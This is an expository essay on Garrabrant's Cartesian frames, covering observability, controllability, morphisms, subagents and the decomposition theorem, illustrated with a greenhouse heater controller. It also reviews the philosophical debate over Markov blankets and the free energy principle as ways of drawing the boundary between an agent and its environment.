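If S is observable, the agent can always act as if it had chosen a₀ when S holds and a₁ when it doesn't. Cold weather is observable in the greenhouse frame because combining any one of the four rules for cold weather with any one for warm weather gives one of the same four rules. For example, combining "always on" for cold weather with "always off" for warm weather gives the third rule, and combining the fourth rule for cold weather with the third for warm weather gives "always off".

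This frame has six sets of two worlds. Four are controllable: comfort, discomfort, heater on and heater off. The other two, cold weather and warm weather, are the observable ones.

This technical sense of "observable" differs from the everyday one because it concerns what the agent's choices can depend on. If a thermometer hangs on the wall but isn't connected to the controller, anyone can read the temperature. It still isn't observable in the controller's frame, because none of the controller's options depends on it.

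### A sensor that might be wrong

Now suppose that the sensor might give the wrong reading. The environment then has four states, because each kind of weather can come with either reading. The worlds are the same as before:

| Rule | Cold, reads "cold" | Cold, reads "warm" | Warm, reads "warm" | Warm, reads "cold" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always on | cold, on | cold, on | warm, on | warm, on |
| always off | cold, off | cold, off | warm, off | warm, off |
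| on if "cold" | cold, on | cold, off | warm, off | warm, on |
| on if "warm" | cold, off | cold, on | warm, on | warm, off |

The weather is no longer observable. To act as "always on" in cold weather and "always off" in warm weather, the controller would need a row containing "cold, on" twice and then "warm, off" twice, but no such row exists. Comfort is no longer ensurable either, because every row contains at least one uncomfortable world.

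The controller with the perfect sensor had nine ensurable sets. This one has seven, with comfort and discomfort missing. A controller with no sensor, which can only leave the heater on or off, has the same seven. It also has the same controllable sets (heater on and heater off) and the same observable sets (only the empty set and W), so these measures don't distinguish a sensor that might be wrong from no sensor.

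In terms of information, the loss is gradual. Suppose that cold and warm weather are equally likely and the controller follows the third rule:

| Chance of a correct reading | Information about the weather | Chance of comfort | Weather observable? | Comfort ensurable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit | 100% | yes | yes |
| 99.9% | 0.989 bits | 99.9% | no | no |
| 90% | 0.531 bits | 90% | no | no |
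| 50% | 0 bits | 50% | no | no |

The frame gives the same answer whether the sensor fails once in a thousand readings or is no better than a coin toss, because the definitions require an option to work in every environment state, however unlikely. This standard is sensible for judging what someone can guarantee, but poor for judging how well a greenhouse usually works. Dropping the two columns in which the sensor is wrong makes comfort controllable again, but only on the assumption that the sensor works.

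In a starker example from Garrabrant, a person who can see the weather decides whether to carry an umbrella, and then a third environment state is added to rain and sun, in which a meteor strikes before the person is born. The new column contains the same world in every row, so the person can no longer control anything. They can still ensure that they carry an umbrella unless a meteor strikes, and the weather is still observable. The meteor strike is observable too, because every option has the same result when it happens, so any option carries out whatever a conditional plan requires in that case. A power cut would affect the greenhouse controller in the same way if the greenhouse's worlds recorded it only as "no power".

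### Why no set is both controllable and observable

In the first greenhouse frame, the controllable sets and the observable sets didn't overlap. Garrabrant proves that this is true of every frame whose environment has at least one state.

The proof first shows that if S is observable, every column lies either entirely inside S or entirely outside it. Suppose some column e contains worlds both inside and outside S. Then a₀ · e is outside S for some option a₀, and a₁ · e is inside S for some option a₁. Since S is observable, some option a copies a₀ when S holds and a₁ when it doesn't. But if a · e is in S, it equals a₀ · e, which is outside S. If a · e is outside S, it equals a₁ · e, which is inside S. Both cases are impossible, so no such column exists.

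If S is controllable, one row lies entirely inside S and another entirely outside it, so every column contains a world in S and a world outside S. If there is at least one column, S therefore can't be observable.

In the greenhouse, let S be the fact that the heater is on. If the controller could observe S in the technical sense, it would have an option that turns the heater off if it is on and on if it is off. No heater setting is consistent with that rule. A rule based on the heater's setting a minute ago would be consistent, but that setting is a different fact, which the controller can no longer change. The theorem thus suggests that the facts an agent can observe come earlier in time than the facts it can control.

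The converse of the first step is false. In the frame with the unreliable sensor, every column has only one kind of weather, but the weather isn't observable. So the environment can completely determine a fact without the agent being able to respond to it.

The same argument shows that a set that is both ensurable and observable must contain the whole image. If S is ensurable, every column contains at least one world in S. If S is also observable, every column lies entirely inside S, so the resulting world is in S whatever the agent does.

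The extreme cases show how far "observable" departs from its ordinary meaning. If an agent has only one option, every set is observable, because a₀ and a₁ must be the same option and there is nothing to combine. A controller stuck on "always off" can therefore observe every set, even though it can't control any. If the environment has only one state, the agent's choice alone determines the world. The agent can then control any fact that is true in some worlds of the image and false in others, so it can't observe any of these facts.

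### Duplicate rows and columns

Two frames can have different matrices but describe the same choices. Suppose the controller can also switch an indicator light on or off, but the descriptions of the worlds don't include the light. The matrix then has eight rows instead of four, forming four identical pairs. Garrabrant and colleagues treat options with identical outcomes as the same option, and likewise for environment states.

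Deleting duplicate rows and columns until none remain gives the frame's biextensional collapse. Two frames are biextensionally equivalent if their collapses are the same apart from the names of the options and environment states. Equivalent frames have the same image and the same ensurable, controllable and observable sets, so the differences between them mostly don't matter in the theory.

Suppose the wire from the unreliable sensor to the controller breaks, so that only the first two rules remain. The matrix still has four columns, but the two cold columns are now identical, as are the two warm ones. Its collapse is

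| Option | Cold | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| on | cold, on | warm, on |
| off | cold, off | warm, off |

which is the frame of a controller that never had a sensor. With the wire intact, the 4-by-4 matrix has no duplicates, so it isn't equivalent to this one, although the two have the same ensurable, controllable and observable sets.

In the greenhouse with two sensors that always agree, the controller had two minimal blankets. In a frame, "heat if the first sensor reads 'cold'" and "heat if the second sensor reads 'cold'" are duplicate rows, so the collapse merges them. If the worlds recorded which sensor the controller used, the rows would differ and the collapse would keep both, so equivalence depends on what the worlds record.

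### Comparing agents

A morphism is a way of matching one frame with another. Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆) be frames over the same worlds. A morphism from C to D consists of a function g from A to B and a function h from F to E, such that

a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f

for every option a in A and every environment state f in F. The options go forwards, from C to D, while the environment states go backwards. If C's agent had to face D's environment, g would translate each of its options into one of D's, and the result would be the same as if the option had met a state from its own environment. Garrabrant reads the existence of a morphism from C to D as meaning that D's agent is at least as strong as C's.

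Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a driver who is choosing between a seaside road and a highway. The numbers are how much the driver likes each outcome:

| Road | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| countryside | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The driver at first knows only the first two roads, then discovers the third. There is a morphism from the two-road frame to the three-road frame that sends each road and each kind of weather to itself. There is no morphism in the other direction, because the countryside road gives a 6 and the smaller matrix contains no 6.

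Morphisms also explain why the unreliable sensor seemed worthless. There is a morphism from the frame without a sensor to the frame with the unreliable one, which sends "on" to "always on" and "off" to "always off", and sends each of the four environment states back to its weather. It exists because a controller can ignore its sensor. There is also a morphism in the other direction, which matches cold weather with "cold, reads 'cold'" and warm weather with "warm, reads 'cold'". The sensor reads "cold" in both states, so the rule "on if 'cold'" acts like "on", and the rule "on if 'warm'" acts like "off". This works because the function h doesn't have to use every state of the first environment, so it can be limited to states in which the reading is the same whatever the weather.

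Each controller is therefore at least as strong as the other. The controller with the perfect sensor is strictly stronger than both, because there are morphisms from their frames to its frame but none in the other direction. This ordering compares what agents can guarantee in the worst case, so a controller doesn't rank higher for having a sensor that is only usually right.

### Coarser and finer worlds

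The modeller also chooses how much detail to include in the worlds. If p is a function from a detailed set of worlds W onto a less detailed set V, the modeller can turn a frame over W into a frame over V by replacing each world w in the matrix with p(w). The options and environment states stay the same.

Garrabrant and colleagues use the example of someone who is getting a snack. There may be oranges or apples, with or without chocolate. The person can ask for chocolate or not, and gets fruit if they don't ask or if there is none:

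| Option | Oranges | Apples | Oranges and chocolate | Apples and chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ask for chocolate | orange | apple | chocolate | chocolate |
| don't ask | orange | apple | orange | apple |

Suppose that we care only about how much the person enjoys the snack, which is 2 for either fruit and 3 for chocolate. The first two columns then become identical, and so do the last two. Collapsing the frame leaves two columns:

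| Option | Only fruit | Fruit and chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| ask for chocolate | 2 | 3 |
| don't ask | 2 | 2 |

The kind of fruit has dropped out of the problem, because it made no difference to the person's enjoyment.

Going from coarse worlds to finer ones is harder, because one coarse world may correspond to several finer ones. In the greenhouse, "comfortable" could mean "cold, on" or "warm, off". Garrabrant and colleagues solve this by letting the agent determine the coarse world as before, while the environment also chooses how to fill in the missing details. Dropping these details again gives a frame equivalent to the original coarse one.

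The level of detail can change what is observable. In an example from *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, an AI receives a number and must answer whether it is prime. Calculating the answer heats the machine, and the AI can also waste energy without calculating anything:

| Strategy | Number is prime | Number is not prime |
|---|---|---|
| calculate, answer correctly | right, hot | right, hot |
| calculate, answer wrongly | wrong, hot | wrong, hot |
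| answer "prime" without thinking | right, cool | wrong, cool |
| answer "not prime" without thinking | wrong, cool | right, cool |
| waste energy, answer "prime" | right, hot | wrong, hot |
| waste energy, answer "not prime" | wrong, hot | right, hot |

The worlds also record whether the number is prime. If we ignore the heat, the last two rows duplicate the two above them. The remaining four rows have the same structure as the greenhouse with the perfect sensor, so whether the number is prime is observable. If we include the heat, primality isn't observable. Combining the two strategies that involve no thinking would require a row in which the AI always answers correctly and stays cool, and there is no such row.

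*Functors and Coarse Worlds* proves that this can happen only in one direction. If both descriptions can express a fact and it is observable in the finer one, it is also observable in the coarser one. Whether a fact is ensurable or controllable doesn't change. In both descriptions, for example, the AI can control whether its answer is right. Observability can change because observing a fact requires an option that exactly matches a₀ in some worlds and a₁ in others, and more detail gives the options more ways to differ. The greenhouse's weather would stop being observable if reading the sensor used battery power and the worlds recorded the battery's charge.

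### Probability and time

A frame has no probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues list adding them as future work, because without probabilities over the environment states, one can't say that an agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. Utilities are easier to add, since the worlds can be numbers, as in the snack example.

Baltieri and colleagues model the environment and the agent as channels, which can serve as a probabilistic counterpart to a Cartesian frame. Like the frame's matrix, the environment channel covers actions that the agent never takes.

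Baltieri and colleagues also define a restricted environment model, which covers only the actions that have positive probability when this particular agent and environment interact. They prove that the joint process of agent and environment completely determines this model. In terms of frames, the restricted model corresponds to the rows that the agent actually uses. In the hidden-coin example, the full environment model is infinite, but the restricted one has six states, one of which only marks actions that the controller never takes at that point.

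A frame also doesn't represent time within an option. It can still describe a long process, because an option can be a complete plan and a world can be a complete history. Suppose a frame covers two hours in the greenhouse, and each option is a plan for setting the heater every hour based on the readings so far. The second hour's weather isn't observable in this frame, because no plan can make the heater's first setting depend on it. The controller can respond to that weather an hour later, but showing this requires a second frame, in which the first hour's decision is part of the environment.

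### Frames with a thick boundary

Finally, a frame has no boundary layer. We used the blanket to identify the greenhouse's inputs and outputs, but the finished matrix has only two sides, the agent and the environment. The reading became part of the environment's state, and the heater's setting became part of the world.

*Boundaries vs Frames* sketches a "thick frame", which keeps the layer. Garrabrant illustrates it with a world whose states are continuous functions on a space, such as the temperature at every point. The agent's state is the part of the function inside some region, including its edge, and the environment's state is the part outside, also including the edge. The two parts have to agree along the edge, so not every agent state is compatible with every environment state, and S = A × E is false. But once the state b of the edge is fixed, the two parts can vary freely. In symbols,

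S = the union, over all b, of A_b × E_b,

where A_b and E_b are the agent states and environment states that match b. An ordinary frame is the case in which the boundary has only one possible state, so that the two sides have nothing to agree on.

In the greenhouse, the boundary can be the reading of an unreliable sensor. The inside is then the reading and the heater's setting, and the outside is the reading and the weather. Each side has four states, but only eight of the sixteen pairs are possible, because the reading must be the same on both sides. For each reading, either heater setting can occur with either kind of weather, so the reading satisfies Garrabrant's condition.

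This condition resembles the definition of a Markov blanket, but it concerns what is possible, not how probable it is. The frost guard, the switch that turns the heater on whenever it is cold, shows why the difference matters. If the guard never fails, then when the sensor reads "warm", the heater can be off in warm weather but not in cold, so the condition fails. If the guard fails once in a thousand times, every combination is possible again and the condition holds, although nearly as much information gets past the sensor as before. A rare failure therefore makes a leaky boundary count as a perfect thick frame, while also making it impossible to ensure comfort.

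Garrabrant also suggests that the history of an agent's development might count as part of its boundary, since the boundary is whatever screens off the agent from its environment. A path blanket similarly relies on the boundary's history. But the thick frame has no counterpart to the distinction between sensory and active states. Garrabrant acknowledged when publishing the essay that the underlying theory cannot express the direction in which two things become entangled. For example, the condition on the reading would be the same if the reading controlled the weather.

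## Moving the line between agent and environment in a frame

A Cartesian frame fixes one division between agent and environment, but the same situation usually allows others. One person might treat a greenhouse's whole control program as the agent. Another might treat only the part that handles cold weather as the agent, and count the rest of the program as part of its environment. Garrabrant and colleagues define four operations that turn one frame into another:

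- Externalising moves part of the agent's choice into the environment.
- Internalising moves part of the environment into the agent.
- Committing removes some of the agent's options.
- Assuming removes some of the environment's states.

### The four operations in the greenhouse

The controller whose sensor is never wrong has four rules. Each consists of a heater setting x for cold weather and a setting y for warm weather, so we can write it as a pair (x, y). For example, the rule "on if the reading is 'cold'" is (on, off). We write f(x, y, z) for the world that results from rule (x, y) when the weather is z.

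To externalise the choice of what to do in warm weather, we leave x with the agent and move y to the environment:

options (x, y), states z → options x, states (y, z)

Each combination of x, y and z still gives the world f(x, y, z). The environment now has four states, but y makes no difference when it is cold, so two of the columns are identical. Deleting one of them leaves a 2-by-3 matrix:

| Setting for cold weather | Cold | Warm, y = on | Warm, y = off |
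|---|---|---|---|
| on | cold, on | warm, on | warm, off |
| off | cold, off | warm, on | warm, off |

The agent can no longer ensure comfort, because both rows contain the uncomfortable world "warm, on". It can't prevent comfort either, because both rows contain "warm, off". It can't control any set of worlds, because its choice makes no difference in warm weather, just as the choice of umbrella made no difference when the meteor struck.

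Internalising reverses this. We put the duplicate column back, so that the environment's states are pairs again, and return y to the agent. If we also internalise the weather, the agent's options become triples (x, y, z) and the environment has only one state. After we delete duplicates, four options remain, one for each world, so the agent can ensure any non-empty set of worlds, including the set in which the weather is cold. The definition allows this even if no real controller could change the weather.

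Now suppose the original agent commits to choosing between the two constant settings, "always on" and "always off". The matrix shrinks to 2 by 2 and becomes the same as the matrix for a controller without a sensor. The weather is no longer observable in the frame, because the commitment removed the two rules that respond to the reading.

If we instead assume that it is cold, the warm column disappears, and the two warm worlds drop out of the image. Rules with the same setting for cold weather become duplicates, so two options remain, with the outcomes "cold, on" and "cold, off". *Committing, Assuming, Externalizing, and Internalizing* applies the same operation to the meteor example, where assuming that no meteor strikes restores the person's control over the umbrella.

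| Frame | Size without duplicates | Worlds in image | Comfort ensurable? | "Heater on" ensurable? | Weather observable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 4 × 2 | 4 | yes | yes | yes |
| externalise the warm-weather setting | 2 × 3 | 4 | no | no | yes |
| internalise the weather | 4 × 1 | 4 | yes | yes | no |
| commit to the constant settings | 2 × 2 | 4 | no | yes | no |
| commit to "on if 'cold'" | 1 × 2 | 2 | yes | no | yes, trivially |
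| assume cold weather | 2 × 1 | 2 | yes | yes | yes, trivially |

An agent can also commit to a fact instead of a list of options. Committing to comfort keeps only the rows whose worlds are all comfortable, which here leaves one rule. A related operation removes exactly those rows and keeps the other three. This is much weaker than committing to discomfort, which would leave only the rule "on if the reading is 'warm'", because it also keeps the two constant settings, which give comfort in one kind of weather and discomfort in the other.

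Some of the changes in the table follow a general pattern. Garrabrant (2020), in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, proves that if there is a morphism (g, h) from frame C to frame D, then D's agent can ensure and control everything that C's agent can. For ensurable sets, the proof is that if option a in C guarantees S, then a · h(f) is in S for every environment state f of D. Since a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f, the option g(a) guarantees S in D.

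Committing and externalising cannot make a new set ensurable or controllable, because each has a morphism from the new frame to the old one. For committing, the morphism sends every option and every environment state to itself. For externalising, it uses a fixed value of y and sends x to (x, y) and z to (y, z). Internalising and assuming can make new sets ensurable or controllable, because their morphisms go from the old frame to the new one. Committing can remove observability or restore it. The weather stopped being observable when the agent committed to two rules, but it is observable again if the agent commits to one, since an agent with a single option can observe everything in the technical sense.

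### Why externalising and internalising preserve the image

A frame with options (x, y) and states z has the image

{f(x, y, z) : x ∈ X, y ∈ Y, z ∈ Z}.

A frame with options x and states (y, z) has the same image as one with options (x, y) and states z, because the same triples occur in both and f maps each triple to the same world in both frames. Deleting duplicate rows or columns doesn't change the image either, since at least one copy of each remains. Externalising and internalising therefore neither add nor remove possible worlds.

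Committing and assuming can't add worlds, because they only delete rows or columns. They remove a world if it appears only in the deleted rows or columns. The commitment to constant settings keeps all four greenhouse worlds, since each appears in one of the two remaining rows. The commitment to "on if the reading is 'cold'" removes both uncomfortable worlds.

### Externalising a choice the agent can respond to

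This calculation relied on writing each rule as a pair. Garrabrant and colleagues also define externalising for options that don't come in pairs. The modeller sorts the options into groups, and the environment then picks the group. The agent decides in advance which option it would take from each group. If B is the set of groups, the agent's new options are functions q that pick one member q(b) from each group b, and

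q ⋆ (b, e) = q(b) · e.

If we group the four greenhouse rules by their setting for warm weather, the agent can let its cold-weather setting depend on the group, as if it learned the group before choosing. It now has four options instead of two, and the matrix is 4 by 4. The agent still can't ensure comfort, because every row contains "warm, on".

The image is again unchanged. Every q(b) is one of the original options, so no new worlds appear. Every original option a belongs to some group b, and some function q picks a from that group, so no worlds disappear either.

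The flexibility matters more for a controller without a sensor, which can only leave the heater on or off. Suppose we internalise the weather, so that the agent chooses both the weather and the heater setting. We then group these four options by weather and externalise the choice of group. The agent now chooses a heater setting for each kind of weather, which gives it the same four rules as the controller with the perfect sensor. Moving the weather into the agent and out again has therefore given the controller a sensor. The definition for pairs would have returned us to the controller without one.

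Externalising a fact can leave it unobservable. Garrabrant gave an example in reply to a reader's comment on *Committing, Assuming, Externalizing, and Internalizing*, which had suggested that externalising a fact always makes it observable. In the example, a person chooses whether to carry an umbrella, and the environment determines whether it rains. Externalising the rain changes nothing, because the rain was never part of the person's choice, so the person still can't observe it. But a fact does become observable if we internalise it and then externalise it, as happened to the weather in the greenhouse. These two steps leave a controller that already has a perfect sensor unchanged, apart from duplicates.

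### Teams and their members

We can treat a corporation as a single agent, or we can treat its sales department, its finance department or one of its employees as an agent. Garrabrant and colleagues call the smaller agents subagents of the larger one. An assistant in the sales department can be a subagent of that department and of the corporation without being a subagent of the finance department.

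In the formal definition, the subagent plays a game that determines what the larger agent does. Let D = (B, F, ⋆) be the frame of a team. The game is another frame, M, whose "worlds" are the team's options. One member chooses a, the other members choose m, and together they produce the team option a · m. This option then meets a state f of the team's own environment. From the member's point of view, the environment consists of both m and f, and the resulting world is

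(a · m) ⋆ f.

A frame C is a subagent of D if, apart from duplicates, it has this form for some game M.

C is a multiplicative subagent of D if every option of the team can occur as an outcome of the game. Equivalently, apart from duplicates, C results from externalising part of D's choice. It is called multiplicative because the team's options are then pairs (x, y), which form a product X × Y. C is an additive subagent of D if the other members have no influence on the game, so that C's agent picks from some of D's options. Equivalently, C results from a commitment, and adding the missing options gives D back. The driver who knows only the seaside road and the highway is an additive subagent of the driver who also knows the countryside road.

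Suppose the greenhouse has two managers, one who sets the heater for cold weather and one who sets it for warm weather. The first manager's frame is the 2-by-3 matrix above, and the second manager's has the same structure with cold and warm weather swapped. Neither manager can control anything in the technical sense, but together they can control comfort.

Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that this could help philosophers study whether rational individuals can form an irrational group. Social choice theory usually asks how to combine the members' preferences over a shared list of alternatives. In a Cartesian frame, the group has its own options, which can differ from its members', so philosophers can apply the same standard of rationality to the group and each member.

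The members of a team can also be the same agent at different times. *Time in Cartesian Frames* models an agent that persists through time as a sequence of multiplicative subagents, each representing the agent from a certain time onwards. Along the sequence, the collection of controllable sets can only shrink and the collection of observable sets can only grow. In a two-hour heating plan, for example, once we externalise the first hour's setting, the remaining agent can no longer change it, but every remaining option can respond to the second hour's weather.

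Externalising doesn't always have this effect on observability. When we externalised the greenhouse's warm-weather setting, the number of observable sets rose from four to eight. But suppose that the second manager decides only whether the warm-weather setting is the same as the cold-weather setting or the opposite. The two managers together still have all four rules. Externalising the second manager's decision, and deleting the duplicate column, leaves:

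| Setting for cold weather | Cold | Warm, same | Warm, opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | cold, on | warm, on | warm, off |
| off | cold, off | warm, off | warm, on |

The first manager can't observe the weather in this frame. To act like "on" in cold weather and like "off" in warm weather, the manager would need a row containing "cold, on", "warm, off" and "warm, on", in that order, but there is none. The manager can observe only the empty set and the set of all four worlds. So what a member can observe depends on how the team divides its choice, even when the team's options stay the same.

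### The decomposition theorem

Some subagents are neither purely additive nor purely multiplicative. Suppose someone disconnects the greenhouse's sensor, and two people now operate the heater with one switch each. The heater runs only if both switches are closed, so the person at the first switch can ensure that it is off but not that it is on. This person is a subagent of the original controller, but the two people together can't carry out all four of the controller's rules.

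We can describe the change in two steps. The controller first commits to the two constant settings, which gives the frame of the two people together. We then externalise the second switch, which leaves the frame of the person at the first switch. Three of the four combinations of switch positions leave the heater off, so the four give only two distinct rules, but the definitions ignore duplicates.

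Garrabrant and colleagues prove that two steps are always enough. According to their decomposition theorem, C₀ is a subagent of C₁ exactly when there is a frame C₂ such that

- C₂ is an additive subagent of C₁, and
- C₀ is a multiplicative subagent of C₂.

To prove this, suppose that C₀ is a subagent of C₁, and let M be the game that C₀'s agent plays. Some of C₁'s options may never occur as outcomes of M. Let C₂ be the frame that remains if C₁'s agent commits to the options that do occur. Then C₂ is an additive subagent of C₁. Playing M inside C₂ gives the same frame as playing it inside C₁, because the deleted options never occur in M and the environment is unchanged. Every option of C₂ occurs in M, so C₀ is a multiplicative subagent of C₂.

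Conversely, both kinds of subagent are subagents in the general sense, and a subagent of a subagent is also a subagent because one game can be nested inside another. The outcome of the inner game is an option in the outer game, whose outcome is an option of the largest agent.

Two agents can also be subagents of each other, so a subagent isn't always a smaller part of a larger agent. Suppose a household can turn its heater on or off. One member can choose "on", choose "off", or leave the decision to the other member. The first member is a multiplicative subagent of the household, because the other member's decision is part of the first member's environment. But if the first member commits to not delegating, the other member's decision makes no difference. Once we delete the duplicate environments, we are left with the household's frame, so the household is also an additive subagent of its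 first member.

### Comparing two proposed lines

With these operations, we can say exactly how two descriptions of a situation differ. Suppose one person gives the greenhouse controller four options, while another says the program is fixed and gives it only the rule "on if the reading is 'cold'". Applying a commitment to the first frame produces the second. The two people disagree about what could happen, because only the first frame contains the uncomfortable worlds.

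If a third person describes the same four rules as the joint work of two managers, that description differs from the first person's by externalising. The two people agree about which world follows from each combination of settings and weather, and disagree only about which parts of that combination the agent chooses. A fourth person might start with an unreliable sensor and assume it is right by leaving out the states in which it is wrong. A record of the sensor's errors would show how risky that assumption is.

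*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* notes that the same set of worlds allows many frames, some of which look like subagents of others, while others look more like independent agents. The two managers look more like independent agents. Of the two, only the first can rule out the world "cold, off", and only the second can rule out "warm, on". A subagent in the greenhouse can't ensure anything that the larger agent can't, so neither manager is a subagent of the other.

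But none of the operations gives a reason to prefer one frame to another. The theory allows internalising the weather just as it allows returning the warm-weather setting to the controller, and both preserve the image. To reject the frame in which the controller chooses the weather, one needs to know something about the greenhouse that the matrix doesn't contain, for example that changing the program doesn't affect the weather.

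## Choosing among several acceptable boundaries

Both tools usually allow more than one division of the same situation, as in the greenhouse example. Either something about the greenhouse makes one division correct, or the modeller has to choose.

*A Recursive Decomposition Framework for Causal Structure Learning* (2026) gives the standard result that, in a causal graph without loops, each variable has exactly one minimal Markov blanket among the variables in the model if faithfulness holds. Exceptions can arise when some combinations of values are impossible, as with the twin sensors that always agree. Otherwise, a modeller who has listed the variables and picked an inside has no further choice about the blanket. The dispute over Markov blankets is largely about whether anything in the world determines those two choices.

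### Pearl blankets and Friston blankets

Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish two uses of Markov blankets, which they name after Pearl and Friston. A Pearl blanket is a feature of a model and serves only as an aid to estimation. A Friston blanket is supposed to be a real boundary between a living thing and its surroundings, such as a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues compare the first to the contour lines on a map and the second to mountains and rivers. They argue that many researchers treat Pearl blankets as Friston blankets, and so use well-established results about models to support claims about where organisms or minds end.

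Their main example is Friston's 2013 simulation of a "primordial soup", in which particles drift through a fluid and affect one another at short range. Friston recorded the electrochemical influences between particles, took the eight most densely connected particles as the inside, and used the graph rule to find their blanket. The blanket particles surrounded the eight rather like a membrane, as one would expect when particles influence only their neighbours. The membrane might have been somewhere else if Friston had also counted the Newtonian forces in the simulation, or had picked more or fewer than eight particles.

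Even when everyone agrees on the graph, a blanket can contain surprising things. When a doctor taps a patient's knee with a hammer, nerve cells in the spinal cord respond and the leg kicks. The same cells also respond to commands from the patient's brain:

patient's intention → motor command → spinal neurons → movement

doctor's intention → hammer → spinal neurons

Suppose the inside is the motor command. Its parent is the patient's intention, its child is the activity of the spinal neurons, and that activity's other parent is the doctor's hammer. All three belong to the blanket, so the hammer is part of the patient's boundary. The greenhouse example has the same oddity, because the heater's blanket includes the weather.

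In one of the 35 commentaries the journal printed with the article, the physician Rainer Spiegel objects that this reflex involves only a single synapse and bypasses the patient's intentions. His corrected graph runs from the doctor's intention through the hammer and the spinal neurons to the movement. This graph is physiologically more accurate, but the hammer is still in the neurons' blanket, now as a sensory state.

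A more detailed graph would put the tendon and a sensory nerve between the hammer and the spinal neurons. The nerve would then replace the hammer in the blanket. Bruineberg and colleagues take this to show that where a blanket lies depends on how finely someone describes the chain of causes, and there may always be another cause closer to the brain. Anyone who wants to use a model to find a real boundary must first explain why it is the right model, and once they have done so, it's unclear what the blanket adds.

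Kiefer and Hohwy, in another commentary, defend a more realist view. They point out that hikers expect the ground to rise where the contour lines show it rising, so contour lines also describe the terrain. If a system contains many sets of conditional dependencies, all of them can be real. This is a good answer to the claim that blankets are only features of models, but it doesn't single out one blanket as *the* boundary of an organism. Kiefer and Hohwy don't think it needs to, because in their view we can tell organisms from their environments well enough without the free energy principle. They find the principle interesting for its account of how systems maintain their boundaries.

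### One concept or two

Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, replies that Pearl and Friston blankets are the same mathematical object, which appears in static models in the first case and in changing systems in the second. Ramstead compares them to the number 1, which is the same number among the natural numbers as among the real numbers, even though no natural number lies between 1 and 2 and infinitely many real numbers do.

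The definition of conditional independence is the same in both settings, but results don't carry over automatically, just as a true statement about the natural numbers can be false of the real numbers. In the one-way chain of outdoor temperature, sensor and running average, for example, the causal graph guaranteed a path blanket but not a steady-state one. In their response to the commentaries, Bruineberg and colleagues add that Friston's blankets must meet further conditions. If a system's next state depends only on its present state, the present separates the past from the future, which makes it a Markov blanket in the ordinary sense. Friston agrees, but doesn't count it as a blanket of the steady state.

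Ramstead also argues that the free energy principle is compatible with instrumentalism, the view that scientific models are useful fictions. On this view, a model of an organism's boundary is a tool that scientists can improve by checking how well it accounts for the data. This answers the charge of confusing the map with the territory, but it gives up the claim that scientists can use the mathematics to discover where a mind really ends. Other defenders don't want to give up that claim. In his own commentary, Friston answers "Yes" to the question of whether the theory uses blankets in an ontological sense, as claims about what exists.

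*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (Seth, Korbak and Tschantz, 2022) places the two interpretations at the ends of a continuum. A researcher might start by using a blanket as a tool for analysing a cell, then add to the model the processes by which the cell produces its own membrane. As the model describes more of the cell's mechanism, it becomes more reasonable to regard the model's boundary as real.

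Bruineberg and colleagues like the idea of a spectrum but disagree about where the two kinds of blanket belong on it. Someone can treat a Friston blanket as a useful fiction, or use a Pearl blanket to find a real feature of the world. How literally to take a blanket is therefore a separate question from which mathematical conditions it meets. Possati separates these questions in the work on cups, where the derivations don't depend on reading the blanket as a physical surface. Sánchez-Cañizares (2022), in *Markov blankets as boundary conditions*, thinks blankets may well be real boundaries, but this depends on how physics distinguishes a system from its environment.

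### The Markov blanket trick

Raja, Valluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Markov Blanket Trick*, object more broadly that the free energy principle is just a way of extending Bayesian inference to every domain by means of Markov blankets. This extension is the trick in the title. Once something has a blanket, one can describe its inside as inferring what lies outside from the state of the blanket. If one can draw blankets everywhere, one can find inference everywhere, and we learn little about any particular thing from describing it this way.

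Bruineberg and colleagues point to an analysis of the Watt governor, a pair of spinning weights that regulates the speed of a steam engine. The analysis treats the governor as minimising free energy, although few people would call it a cognitive system. Seth and colleagues deal with this case by distinguishing between being a model and having one. To an outside observer, the governor is a model of its environment, but it doesn't have a model that it uses to make inferences. They suggest that saying a system has a model is justified if doing so leads to new, testable predictions.

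Ramstead replied to Raja and colleagues that their argument is valid but has a false premise. The argument is roughly as follows:

1. The free energy principle applies only to things that have Markov blankets.
2. Some things have no Markov blanket.
3. The principle therefore doesn't apply to everything.

A candle flame seems to support the second premise. Friston wrote in 2013 that a flame can't have a Markov blanket, because the gas streaming from its surface destroys any pattern of molecular interactions almost immediately. Ramstead rejects the premise because of later work, including work on "soft" blankets, which nearly all large systems are said to have.

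If this reply succeeds, it protects the scope of the principle but makes blankets less useful for choosing a boundary, because a property that nearly everything has can't be used to distinguish agents from other things. The reply also doesn't address Raja and colleagues' other complaint, that active inference, the associated theory of perception and action, presupposes successful perception and action instead of explaining them.

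### Why there might be several boundaries

In another of the commentaries, the philosopher Mark Sprevak argues that no theory of agents should be expected to give a single boundary, although the critics discussed so far have assumed that one should. Cells, people, groups of people and nations can all count as agents, some lie inside others, and their boundaries cross. Before asking where an agent ends, we have to say what sort of agent we mean, and this determines which variables and kinds of stability matter.

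Sprevak holds that the boundary is real even though it depends on these assumptions. Someone's average coffee consumption depends on whether we count cups or millilitres, but once we choose, there is a fact about what the average is. Sprevak's position lies between the view that the world contains one correct boundary and the view of Abel and colleagues that the choice is arbitrary. It requires researchers to state their assumptions, and Sprevak agrees with Bruineberg and colleagues that they often don't.

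The choice of boundary matters in the debate about where the mind ends. According to the philosopher Jakob Hohwy, the mind begins at the sensory receptors and ends mainly in the spinal cord, where the brain delivers its predictions about the body to the motor system. The states at these two places form a Markov blanket, and the mind can only infer what lies beyond it, including most of the body. Clark, in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, accepts that organisms have such blankets but denies that this one is special. Biological agents have many nested blankets, which can change, and which one a theorist emphasises depends on what they want to explain.

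Clark supports this with an experiment by Havas and colleagues, who used Botox to stiffen people's faces and then had them read emotional sentences. The stiffness slowed their reading, which suggests that facial movements play a part in understanding emotional language. It makes sense to include the face in the system when explaining reading speed. But Hohwy could reply that the face affects the brain only through sensory nerves, which are already part of his blanket. The result is compatible with both boundaries.

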